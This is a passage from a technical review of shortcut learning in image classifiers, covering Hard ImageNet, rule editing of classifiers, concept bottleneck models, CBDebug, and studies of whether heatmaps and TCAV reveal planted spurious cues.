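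*SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models on the same 100 classes, using 32 possible cues that GPT-4 proposed for each class. For the fish "tench", reeds were linked to the largest accuracy gap in both Llama 3.2 (22 points) and GPT-4o-mini (5.3 points). Picking the largest of 32 gaps exaggerates the effect, since some would be large by chance.

### Hard ImageNet

The 15 classes with five spurious features include "swimming cap", "hockey puck" and "balance beam". These classes had no core features to supply masks, so for *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had workers outline the objects in 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. A small DeiT still chose the original class out of 1,000 more than half the time, whether the researchers greyed out the object, greyed out a box around it, or covered that box with a neighbouring piece of the image.

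The objects in these classes are often small and off-centre, and the standard cropping step sometimes removes them altogether. When that happens, the network can only get the right answer from the surroundings, so both training and testing reward the shortcut. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports a similar pattern across ImageNet, with stronger background cues in images where the object is smaller or less central.

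Moayeri and colleagues trained new final layers for the 15 classes and tried two corrections, CoRM and retraining on equal numbers of images with strong and weak cues. In the table, "covered" means a neighbouring piece of the picture hides the object, so a lower figure is better. Guessing among the 15 classes would be right about 7% of the time.

| Training of the final layer | ResNet-50, intact | ResNet-50, covered | DeiT, intact | DeiT, covered |
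|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 67.4% | 96.8% | 81.2% |
| CoRM | 92.9% | 68.3% | 96.4% | 80.8% |
| Balanced cues | 94.4% | 66.7% | 96.7% | 77.9% |
| Both | 91.3% | 63.9% | 96.5% | 77.8% |

Even with the best correction, the networks still predicted the missing object most of the time. All the earlier layers stayed fixed, so these results don't rule out a larger gain from retraining the whole network.

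### Limits of the labels

Five features per class are too few for a complete audit. In the first study, spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks of importance than at the top three, so there are probably many more at lower ranks. A class without a spurious label may still have shortcuts among the features that weren't checked.

The workers' answers also depended on the wording of the question. When Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label, workers called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The final question asked whether the feature was part of the object. This is easier to answer, but workers would label an irrelevant colour on the object as core. They also need to know the object, which is reasonable to expect for dogs but not for skin lesions or X-rays.

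Some features don't fit either label. A unit can respond to both an object and its surroundings, but the vote gives the whole unit a single label. Neuhaus and colleagues note that with only 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, some units are used for several classes whose images look quite different. Their components reduce this problem, and sparse autoencoders are another way to separate the mixed signals. Later methods also search ImageNet transformers for shortcuts automatically, so the search isn't limited by how many features people can inspect.

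## Rewriting a trained classifier's rules, from 2021

Sometimes a classifier needs a cue replaced rather than deleted. Suppose a network recognises school buses partly by the road under them and fails when snow covers the road. Projecting out the snow direction would remove the snow but not restore the road cue. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, instead changed the weights of one layer so that the rest of the network responds to a snowy road as it does to a bare one. Later methods replace the end of the network with rules based on named concepts, which a user can change directly.

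### A layer as a memory

Bau and colleagues developed the underlying technique in 2020 for image generators, where it could turn every generated dome into a tree. The technique treats a layer as a memory. At each position in the image, the layer receives a list of activations, the key, and turns it into another list, the value. If the layer is linear with weights *W*, the value for a key *k* is *Wk*. The edit replaces *W* with new weights *W*′ that turn the snow key into the road value.

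Many sets of weights would do this, but most would also change the values for grass, sky and everything else. The method therefore allows only changes of the form

*W*′ = *W* + Λ*u*ᵀ, where *u* = *C*⁻¹*d*

Here *d* is the main direction of the snow keys, and *C* is the sum of *kk*ᵀ over the keys of ordinary images. In a linear layer, the edit changes the value for a key *k* by Λ(*u* · *k*). Of all the vectors with the same dot product with *d*, *C*⁻¹*d* has the smallest sum of squared dot products with the ordinary keys, so it changes their values least. An optimiser then finds the vector Λ that brings the layer's output for the snow keys as close as possible to the road values.

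For example, suppose the road key is (1, 0), the snow key is (0, 1), and the layer passes both on unchanged. If *C* is the identity matrix, *u* is (0, 1) and Λ is (1, −1). The edited layer turns any key (*k*₁, *k*₂) into (*k*₁ + *k*₂, 0). The snow key now produces (1, 0), the value for road, and the road key still produces (1, 0). Projecting out snow would have turned the snow key into (0, 0) instead. The risk of such an edit is that the snow on a ski slope now produces the value for road too.

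### One edit from one pair of pictures

For the snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues needed one photograph and an altered copy of it:

1. Take an ImageNet photograph of a police van and mark the road.
2. Make a copy in which a snow texture covers the road.
3. Run the copy through the network and record the activations just before the chosen layer. These are the keys.
4. Run the original through the network and record the activations just after that layer. These are the values.
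5. Find Λ and replace *W* with *W*′.

The procedure doesn't use the label "police van", and one edit takes little more than a minute. Bau and colleagues had used only the keys and values at the marked positions. Using those from the whole picture worked better for classifiers, perhaps because it also trains the layer to leave everything except the road unchanged.

### Snowy roads and handwritten labels

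To test the edit on VGG-16, the researchers collected photographs of vehicles and related objects on snowy roads, about 20 for each of six classes and nine for "traffic light". The edit reduced errors in several of these classes, even though none of them was "police van". Training the network a little further on the same altered picture and its label, known as fine-tuning, did not help. On 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow, the edit lowered accuracy from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly.

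This edit helps the network in unfamiliar weather, but it doesn't make it less reliant on backgrounds. If the network used the road as a shortcut for "school bus" before the edit, it still does, and it now treats snow as a road. The edit wouldn't help it recognize a bus parked in a field.

The second test did target a shortcut. CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies many household objects as an iPod if someone attaches a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six objects with this label and confirmed that blank paper did not mislead the model. They then edited one layer so that it produced the same values for the written word as for a blank area. One edit used a labelled teapot, and another used a picture of a can opener with the word typed on it. Each edit corrected all the errors. The can opener edit is the better test because the teapot was also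 one of the six objects.

Fine-tuning all the layers from the edited one onwards also corrected many errors, but the model then associated the word "iPod" with teapots and recognised fewer real iPods. This may be because fine-tuning rewards any change that makes "teapot" more likely for the picture, while the edit specifies how the model should treat the word.

Both tests were small, so the researchers also generated test cases automatically. One program located a concept such as a wheel in existing photographs, and another redrew it in a different texture, such as wood. They edited each network with three examples from one class and counted how many errors in other classes this corrected. Editing often corrected more than 20% of the errors in those classes, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it corrected. These results include only settings that lowered overall accuracy by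 at most 0.25 percentage points. Edits made without the restriction on the form of the weight change overfitted to the few examples and corrected far fewer errors.

The redrawn photographs can also expose shortcuts. VGG-16's accuracy on "croquet ball" fell by 25% when the grass had a different texture, while its accuracy on "collie" did not change. For "three-toed sloth", redrawing the trees lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 30% but VGG-16's by less than 5%. A developer therefore can't assume that two models share a shortcut for a particular class, even though Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet models tend to share their shortcuts.

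### Rules based on concepts

Deleting "dog" from a classifier's rule for "table" would be a simpler way to specify an edit than painting a cue into a picture, but an ordinary network doesn't have such a rule. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that even when a linear model can read a concept accurately from the activations, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept scores are the inputs to the rule, so a user can change how each concept affects the prediction.

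The original bottleneck models required concept labels for every training image. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid this by converting trained networks. They compute a concept activation vector for each concept, either from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept or from CLIP's representation of its name. An image's score for a concept is its position along that vector. A sparse linear model then predicts the class from these scores, so each class has a short list of weighted concepts.

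The conversion reduces accuracy only slightly when the concepts suffice for the task. With eight dermatological concepts, the converted model had an AUC of 0.947 on skin images, compared with 0.963 for the original network. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. The researchers therefore built a hybrid version, which adds a second linear model that uses the original activations to make up for missing concepts. This raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 68.0%.

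To remove a shortcut, a user sets its weight for a class to zero. This lowers that class's score relative to the others, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried rescaling the remaining weights. If the positive weights for "table" are 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for legs and 0.1 for wood, deleting "dog" leaves a total of 0.4. Multiplying the other two by 2.5 restores the total to 1, with 0.75 for legs and 0.25 for wood.

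They tested this in ten scenarios from MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by the objects that appear together. In one scenario, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, and no test picture of a table did. The researchers deleted the known shortcut and compared the result with fine-tuning on pictures like those in the test.

| Correction | Concept model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
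| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Weight deleted | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Weight deleted, others rescaled | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned on pictures like the test pictures | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Deletion with rescaling improved the concept model almost half as much as fine-tuning did, without any new pictures. It improved the hybrid model less than a third as much as fine-tuning did, where the second linear model can still use the dog. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which direct access to the activations preserves accuracy but makes the concepts describe the model less faithfully.

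### Letting users choose what to delete

In these scenarios, the researchers knew which concept to delete. They then asked 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning to choose which concepts to delete in nine scenarios. For each scenario, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They did not know what the shortcut was or how accurate the model was.

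On average, the volunteers removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. A program that used the test pictures to choose the best deletions reached 74.0%, so the volunteers came close to the best result possible with this kind of edit. Fine-tuning reached 82.4%. Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model when results were averaged across scenarios, but only eight improved it in every scenario.

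The hybrid model gained nearly as much from the volunteers' edits as the concept model did (9.4 points against 9.9), unlike in the first experiment. The second study used concepts from CLIP, which may have left less for the added linear model to supply. The volunteers could easily reject "cat" without knowing anything about the data, because a cat is plainly not part of a keyboard. A dermatologist would find it harder to reject a real but overused sign of melanoma.

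### A rule table for skin images

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, looked for the shortcuts first. They grouped a network's heatmaps much as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done, but combined each heatmap with its image so that the groups depended on appearance as well as location. A person inspected and named the groups. In a network trained on ISIC images from 2019 and 2020, they found dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hair and air pockets. In the groups, rulers were associated with benign predictions, although the classifier of 2018 had more often called lesions with rulers malignant. The same artifact can therefore be a shortcut to either prediction, depending on the data.

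They computed vectors for these five artifacts and for 12 clinical signs, such as irregular streaks. Linear classifiers recognised every artifact in all the test images, but their accuracy on the clinical signs was only 62.5% to 77.5%. A model that predicts from these scores therefore gets much clearer information about the artifacts than about the disease.

A small network then predicts the diagnosis from the 17 scores and expresses its decision as a logical rule. The user marks the concepts to ignore, such as "ruler", in a table of rules that covers the whole dataset. Training then applies the RRR penalty to those concepts' scores, much as Stammer and colleagues had done.

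For testing, Yan and colleagues assembled ConfDerm, which contains 3,576 real images in five parts. In each part, all the training images of one class show the same artifact. In one part, for example, every benign training image has a dark border, but no benign test image does. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| Class and artifact | Original network | Concept scores, no correction | With the user's rule |
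|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, dark corners | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
| Benign, hair | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Benign, dark borders | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Benign, rulers | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Melanoma, air pockets | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

The middle column shows that converting a network to concepts does not correct it. The rule helped greatly with dark corners and hair but much less with the other artifacts, and the gain for rulers was smaller than the variation between runs. For dark corners, the share of melanomas the network recognised rose from 23.5% to 85.0%. Since the two classes are equal in size, these figures imply that accuracy on benign images fell from about 98% to 81%.

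The researchers also tried deleting the weight for dark corners from a linear model and rescaling the rest, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues had done. This gave 57.2%, slightly worse than no correction, because it harmed predictions for benign images. Training the linear model with the penalty gave 47.1%, worse than guessing, while a two-layer network with the same penalty reached 83.1%. It is not obvious why the two differ, since both used the same concept scores.

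They also applied the rule to "dark skin" in a network trained on clinical photographs. The network's AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.600 on dark skin and did not fall on lighter skin, but the gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

### How a shortcut survives deletion

A deleted cue can remain in the scores of other concepts. In the toy model with *a*₁ for cow shape and *a*₂ for grass, suppose the rule uses two concepts, "grass" and "horns". If most photographs of horns show cattle in fields, the vector for "horns" may be (0.6, 0.8). After the user deletes "grass", the rule still gives a camel on grass a higher cow score (0.8) than a cow on sand (0.6).

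The list may also contain several names for one cue. A user who deletes "beach" and "lake" from the rule for waterbirds has to think of "harbor" and "water" too. But if the model relied mostly on the background, deleting them all can leave it with little to classify with.

Deleting a weight is therefore enough only if the other scores contain little information about the cue and the remaining concepts can distinguish the classes. The dog and table example comes close to meeting these conditions, since most signs of a table have nothing to do with dogs, but the waterbird and water example does not.

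Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, observed both problems. When they deleted background concepts from a post-hoc concept model and retrained it on the same Waterbirds images, "water" became a top concept for waterbirds and "bamboo" became one for landbirds. The background still predicted the label in the training data, so the retrained model relied on it through other concepts.

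### Turning a deletion into training weights

Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It first records each training image's scores for the deleted concepts, which provides a rough label for the shortcut without further annotation. It then gives each image a weight by a procedure called permutation weighting:

1. List each image's class together with its scores for the deleted concepts.
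2. Make a second list in which the classes are shuffled at random, so that they no longer have any link with the scores.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability *η* that an entry comes from the shuffled list.
4. Give each image the weight *η* ÷ (1 − *η*).

In the thousand photographs of cows and camels, 490 show a cow on grass and 10 show a cow on sand. After shuffling, each combination would occur about 250 times. If the grass scores are accurate, each photograph of a cow on grass gets a weight of 250 ÷ 490 = 0.51, and each photograph of a cow on sand gets 250 ÷ 10 = 25. The four groups then have equal total weight in training, and grass no longer predicts the label.

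With real concept scores, the weights are less exact. For one user's choices on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land had an average weight of 7.1. Perfect background labels would have given them 14.7, so the weighting removed only part of the correlation.

Because a few images with very large weights can make training unstable, CBDebug also alters images with low weights, which tend to fit the shortcut. For a concept named in words, it blends a picture of a deleted concept into the image, such as bamboo over a waterbird on water, and keeps the label. It then retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

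Six graduate students in computer science marked concepts for deletion in a post-hoc concept model, which has named concepts, and in PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches that it learns from the training pictures. Besides Waterbirds, they worked on a MetaShift task with cats and dogs, where the shortcut was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

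| Correction | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed the post-hoc models. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because PIP-Net used 100 to 200 concepts and so had more left after deletion, while the post-hoc models used only 10 to 30. They describe deletion as setting weights to zero, without the rescaling that provided most of the gain in the earlier MetaShift experiment, so the comparison may understate how much deletion can help.

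CBDebug gave the best result of the four in every column, but its largest gain brought it only to 51.9%, which is barely better than guessing between two classes and varied by about 16 points between sessions. Weighting without altered images did slightly better in that case, at 55.6%. For PIP-Net, Learning from Failure, which uses no human feedback, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. The students' choices therefore added four points on Waterbirds and about one on MetaShift.

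The study doesn't show that users can discover a shortcut unaided. The instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves in snow and told the students that the list of named concepts included some likely shortcuts. Even so, pairs of students who marked the same post-hoc model agreed on only about half of their choices. Agreement was higher for PIP-Net, at 98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift.

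The researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo mark the named concepts. On CelebA, CBDebug with these marks raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. "Male face" disappeared from the top five concepts for dark hair, but the new five included "granite", "mirror" and "house", which are also unrelated to hair colour.

CBDebug also treats a marked concept as irrelevant to every class. This works for telling two kinds of bird apart, but not for ImageNet, where mountains are a shortcut for recognizing skis and a core feature of valleys. A user of a post-hoc concept model can delete "mountain" from the rule for skis and keep it in the rule for valleys.

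## Whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, tested from 2022

The students who corrected models with CBDebug knew that the list of concepts probably included a shortcut, but someone who checks a finished model often has no such hint. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ask whether an explanation would alert an engineer who receives a network without knowing that it detects knee arthritis from hospital tags on the X-rays. They planted shortcuts in networks, so they knew what the explanations should reveal, and checked whether the explanations revealed it.

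### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

The researchers used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five categories of bone age, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added a cue to the training images of only one class. The cue was the text tag "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the hand X-rays, the class with the cue was children before puberty.

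A network trained on such images may still not rely on the cue, so the researchers measured reliance with the spurious score, which is how often adding the cue changes the network's prediction to the class associated with that cue. They classed networks scoring above 0.85 as shortcut models and those scoring below 0.1 for every class and cue as normal. They then compared explanations in three ways.

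| Measure | Explanations compared | Meaning of a high similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Shortcut model on images with the cue, against an ideal explanation that marks only the cue | The method finds the cue |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut model against normal model, both on images without the cue | The method gives no warning |
| False alarm | Normal model against shortcut model, both on images with the cue | The method may raise suspicion about a sound model |

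For heatmaps, they measured similarity with an index that is 1 for identical pictures. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results on the hand X-rays for a plain gradient heatmap and for guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network:

| Measure | Tag, gradient | Tag, guided | Blur, gradient | Blur, guided |
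|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Heatmaps marked the tag but not the blurred background. Another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same blur comparison, so this failure is less certain than the success with the tag. Heatmaps also marked the tag when the network ignored it. Across the three tasks, the normal models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to a map of the tag alone. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until someone removes the tag and checks whether the output changes.

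The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. On the scale used by Adebayo and colleagues, a score of 0.37 means that the two models' heatmaps looked rather different, yet they conclude that heatmaps give no warning when the images lack the cue. The engineer could not use that difference, because she has no sound model to compare hers with. It would also help to know how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ, since training the same network twice can change its heatmaps.

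### Why TCAV needs the shortcut's name

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors examine to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The researchers computed TCAV scores for these regions and for the planted cues. The scores revealed the shortcut when the researchers tested specifically for the tag or the stripes, but TCAV missed the blur even when they tested for it. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps did, since its scores for the normal models showed no reliance on the planted cues.

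The scores for the six hand regions did not reveal the shortcut. A statistical test found no significant difference between the shortcut model's scores and the normal model's for any of the three cues. That doesn't prove the scores were the same, but the formula for TCAV explains why they would be similar. In the toy cow classifier, the sound version's output score is 3*a*₁, where *a*₁ is cow shape, and the shortcut version's is *a*₁ + 3*a*₂, where *a*₂ is grass.

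| Concept tested | Sensitivity, sound model | Sensitivity, shortcut model | TCAV scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow shape | 3 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 3 | 0 and 1 |

The shortcut model depends on cow shape only a third as much as the other model, but the TCAV score ignores the size of the sensitivity. An analyst who tests only "cow shape" and "horns" therefore gets a reassuring result from both models. To distinguish them, the analyst has to think of testing "grass".

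The failure on the blur needs another explanation, because the spurious score had confirmed that the network relied on the blur. The paper doesn't identify the cause. One possibility is that a single direction describes the blur's effect poorly, because a blur removes whatever detail the background had and so changes the activations differently in each picture, whereas a tag adds the same shape every time.

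Adebayo and colleagues also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so nobody has to name them. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur. A third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image had a tag, the top of the ranking contained more tagged images for a shortcut model than for a model without the shortcut. But the user has to choose a tagged image to explain and then notice the tags in the results.

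### The 200-person study

Scores don't measure how people would use the explanations, so the researchers recruited 200 participants for a study with the dog classifier. Fifty-one were machine learning researchers or practitioners, 50 described themselves as very familiar with the field, and the other 99 had little or no familiarity. The control group saw only the model's predictions. Half of the conditions included an explicit warning about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

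The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result in tests that compared each explanation with the control.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

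Only participants who had both TCAV and the warning rejected the shortcut model, with a median rating of 2. Without the warning, no explanation brought the median below the midpoint of the scale.

The explanations still affected ratings. Unwarned participants who saw any of the three explanations rated the shortcut model 3, while the control group rated it 4. Influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model just as much, so they only made people more cautious. However, participants who saw heatmaps or TCAV rated the shortcut model a point lower than the normal one, while the control group did not distinguish between the two.

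The warning may also have contributed less to detection than users' rejection of the faulty model suggests. For TCAV users, it lowered the median by one point for both models, so the gap between the models stayed the same. These users may have rejected the faulty model partly because they had become more suspicious of every model. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a one-point gap can result from a large or small difference in the underlying answers.

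A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found a shortcut, because a person can distrust a model without knowing what is wrong with it. Conversely, people in the pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

### Comparing explanations with a page of predictions

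For their main study, Sixt and colleagues therefore asked directly which features a model used. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. In the training images, colour also helped to predict the class when the legs were ambiguous, and the shape of the body blocks was correlated with the clearer leg positions. The researchers measured what the network had learned by changing one property at a time. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its answers, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

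Each of the 240 participants saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The baseline explanation was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how certain the model was of each animal. A second kind showed counterfactual images, which changed gradually as the model's answer moved from one animal to the other. A third highlighted image regions for concepts that a program had extracted from the model's activations. The researchers excluded poor responses, which left 192 participants.

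| Explanation | All five properties | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of predictions | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Extracted concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Counterfactual images helped people find the colour bias, but overall they were not significantly better than the grid. They also changed the background very slightly, and 12 of the 21 participants who noticed this concluded that the background mattered. The extracted concepts misled people, who did worse than if they had guessed. The highlights for these concepts often covered the whole animal, so they did not separate its colour from its shape or the position of its legs.

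This is poor evidence against TCAV, since these concepts had no names and correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34). It does support sorting the pictures by the model's answer and looking at them before using any explanation. The questionnaire also gave participants an advantage that an auditor may lack, because it named the five properties to consider. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes experiments with 1,150 online workers, in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation.

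### Signals that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged the measures behind the 2022 result. They tested the cause-for-concern measure on an ideal heatmap, which marks exactly what a model uses, and on a useless one made of random noise. The measure could not distinguish the two, giving them nearly identical values of 0.991 and 0.996. Its values for heatmaps and for concept methods also have different units, so they cannot be compared.

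Their alternative replaces the human user with a trained classifier:

1. Choose a cue, and train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that do not.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to recognise from an explanation which kind of network produced it.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, using new images.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information about the shortcut. The researchers tested this on dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. The concept method differs from TCAV in that it predicts concept labels from a network's activations.

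| Data and cue | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every method did better than chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier recognised shortcut models from their heatmaps almost perfectly, even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to a class that never had it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person. Concept extraction did worst in most cases and worked mainly on images that contained the cue, perhaps because a short list of concept values can hold less information than a heatmap.

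This result shows that heatmaps can contain traces of an unseen shortcut, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, and every shortcut model among them relied on the same cue as the shortcut models in the test. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. Training the classifier on models that use squares and testing it on models that use stripes would be closer to the engineer's situation. Real photographs are also far more varied than coloured shapes, and that variety may hide the signal.

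### Three planted cues in chest X-rays

Some heatmap methods do better than those tested in 2022. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark edge) to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. The test images had the same share of cues. As this share rose, the AUC rose to almost 1, so judging the networks by performance would have favoured the worst ones.

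They measured how much of the cue fell within the 10% of pixels that an explanation marked as most important. They used only images in which adding the cue reversed the network's answer, so the network certainly relied on the cue in those images. They also checked whether the explanation changed when the cue did.

SHAP and Attri-Net performed best. SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding combinations of regions, detected the tag extremely well but had trouble detecting the thin lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions on a map for each disease, was the most consistent and the only one to mark the lines in a way people could recognise. Guided backpropagation marked the cues about equally whether or not the network used them, which matches its high false-alarm scores in the earlier experiments.

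Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding reliance on spurious signals, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They gave the scoring program the location of each cue and used only images in which the cue had changed the model's answer. A doctor would have to find such images and recognise that the marked lines are a fault. Attri-Net highlighted signs of an enlarged heart along with the cue, so a doctor would still have to interpret its maps. The researchers call tests with people the ultimate assessment and leave them to future work.

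### Whether concept scores track a growing shortcut

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, returned to the weakness of TCAV that the six hand regions had exposed. Their method measures how much a model uses a concept by covering it. To test "smiling" in a classifier that predicts gender, a vision-language model selects the 50 images that best match the phrase, finds the matching patches and hides them. The concept's attribution for an image is

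attribution = *P*(male | original image) − *P*(male | image with the smile hidden)

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the attribution is 0.15. The method averages the attributions over the selected images and divides by their standard deviation, so concepts with inconsistent effects score low. It needs only the model's outputs.

In the main comparison, for a ResNet-18 on CelebA, the method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with reference values, against 0.32 for TCAV's. But the researchers had also computed the reference values by masking concepts, which favours a masking method, so they added a shortcut test. They put a coloured block in a fixed position, with a different colour for each class, into between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a classifier at each rate. As the block became more common, the classifiers relied on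 it more and did worse on images without it, so the scores of real concepts, such as a smile, should fall.

The table shows how closely the average size of the concept scores followed this decline. A correlation of 1 would be ideal.

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Post-hoc concept models, three versions | −0.84 to 0.71 | −0.63 to −0.28 |

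The paper is inconsistent about whether these are correlations with accuracy on clean images or with the gap in accuracy between clean and altered images. It is also inconsistent about whether they cover four rates or eleven, though the reported *p*-values fit eleven. Neither of TCAV's correlations was significant, which is expected because its score ignores the size of an effect.

Here a shortcut that nobody had listed affected the scores of the listed concepts, a warning sign that was missing with TCAV. But Tokas and colleagues needed a series of classifiers with different amounts of the shortcut to notice it, because a low score on a single model could also mean that the concept is unimportant to the task. The scores fell along with accuracy on images without the block, so anyone with such images could have found the problem by testing the classifier on them. The method also would not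 identify the block unless someone added it to the list. It cannot test concepts without a location, such as lighting, because there is nothing to cover.

### How closely the tests resemble a real audit

Planted cues are mostly stronger and simpler than real ones. In the 2022 experiments, one cue identified one class, and adding it to other images reversed more than 85% of model answers. By contrast, each artifact in the skin images correlated at most modestly with the diagnosis. An explanation that misses a cue as dominant as the blur will probably miss weaker cues of the same kind.

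The experiments were also harder than many audits, because the cause-for-concern test assumes that the auditor sees only images without the cue. An auditor who draws images from the training collection will often see the cue, as with the copyright tag on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Adebayo and colleagues treat a shortcut as known when the user suspects it and chooses images to match, but a heatmap requires only an image, so a user can notice a tag highlighted in the heatmap without having suspected it. TCAV requires the suspicion because it scores only concepts that someone has proposed. The result for unknown shortcuts is therefore more damaging to TCAV than to heatmaps, at least for cues that are visible and have a clear location.

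A quarter of the participants worked in machine learning, and recognising dog breeds requires no medical training. But the participants judged a fixed set of explanations, whereas a professional auditor can examine the training data, request more explanations and edit an image to test a suspicion. For example, dermatologists had noticed the pink tint without a list of cues, and recolouring photographs confirmed its effect.

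Expertise helps most with deciding whether a visible feature belongs to a disease, which a layperson looking at an X-ray cannot do. It helps less with noticing the feature, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the padding on the aeroplane pictures. The 200-person study is therefore a reasonable model of a reviewer who approves or rejects a system from a prepared set of explanations, but a poor one of a team that can investigate further.

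## Describing groups of errors in words, from 2022

An auditor who suspects no particular shortcut can start from the images a model gets wrong. If many of them share a property, such as showing cows on sand, the model may depend on a cue related to that property. An error slice is a set of images that share a property and on which the model does unusually badly. Slice discovery means finding such sets without labels for the property. Since 2022, researchers have used vision-language models to group a model's errors and name what each group has in common. These methods match images with phrases by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those MONET produces.

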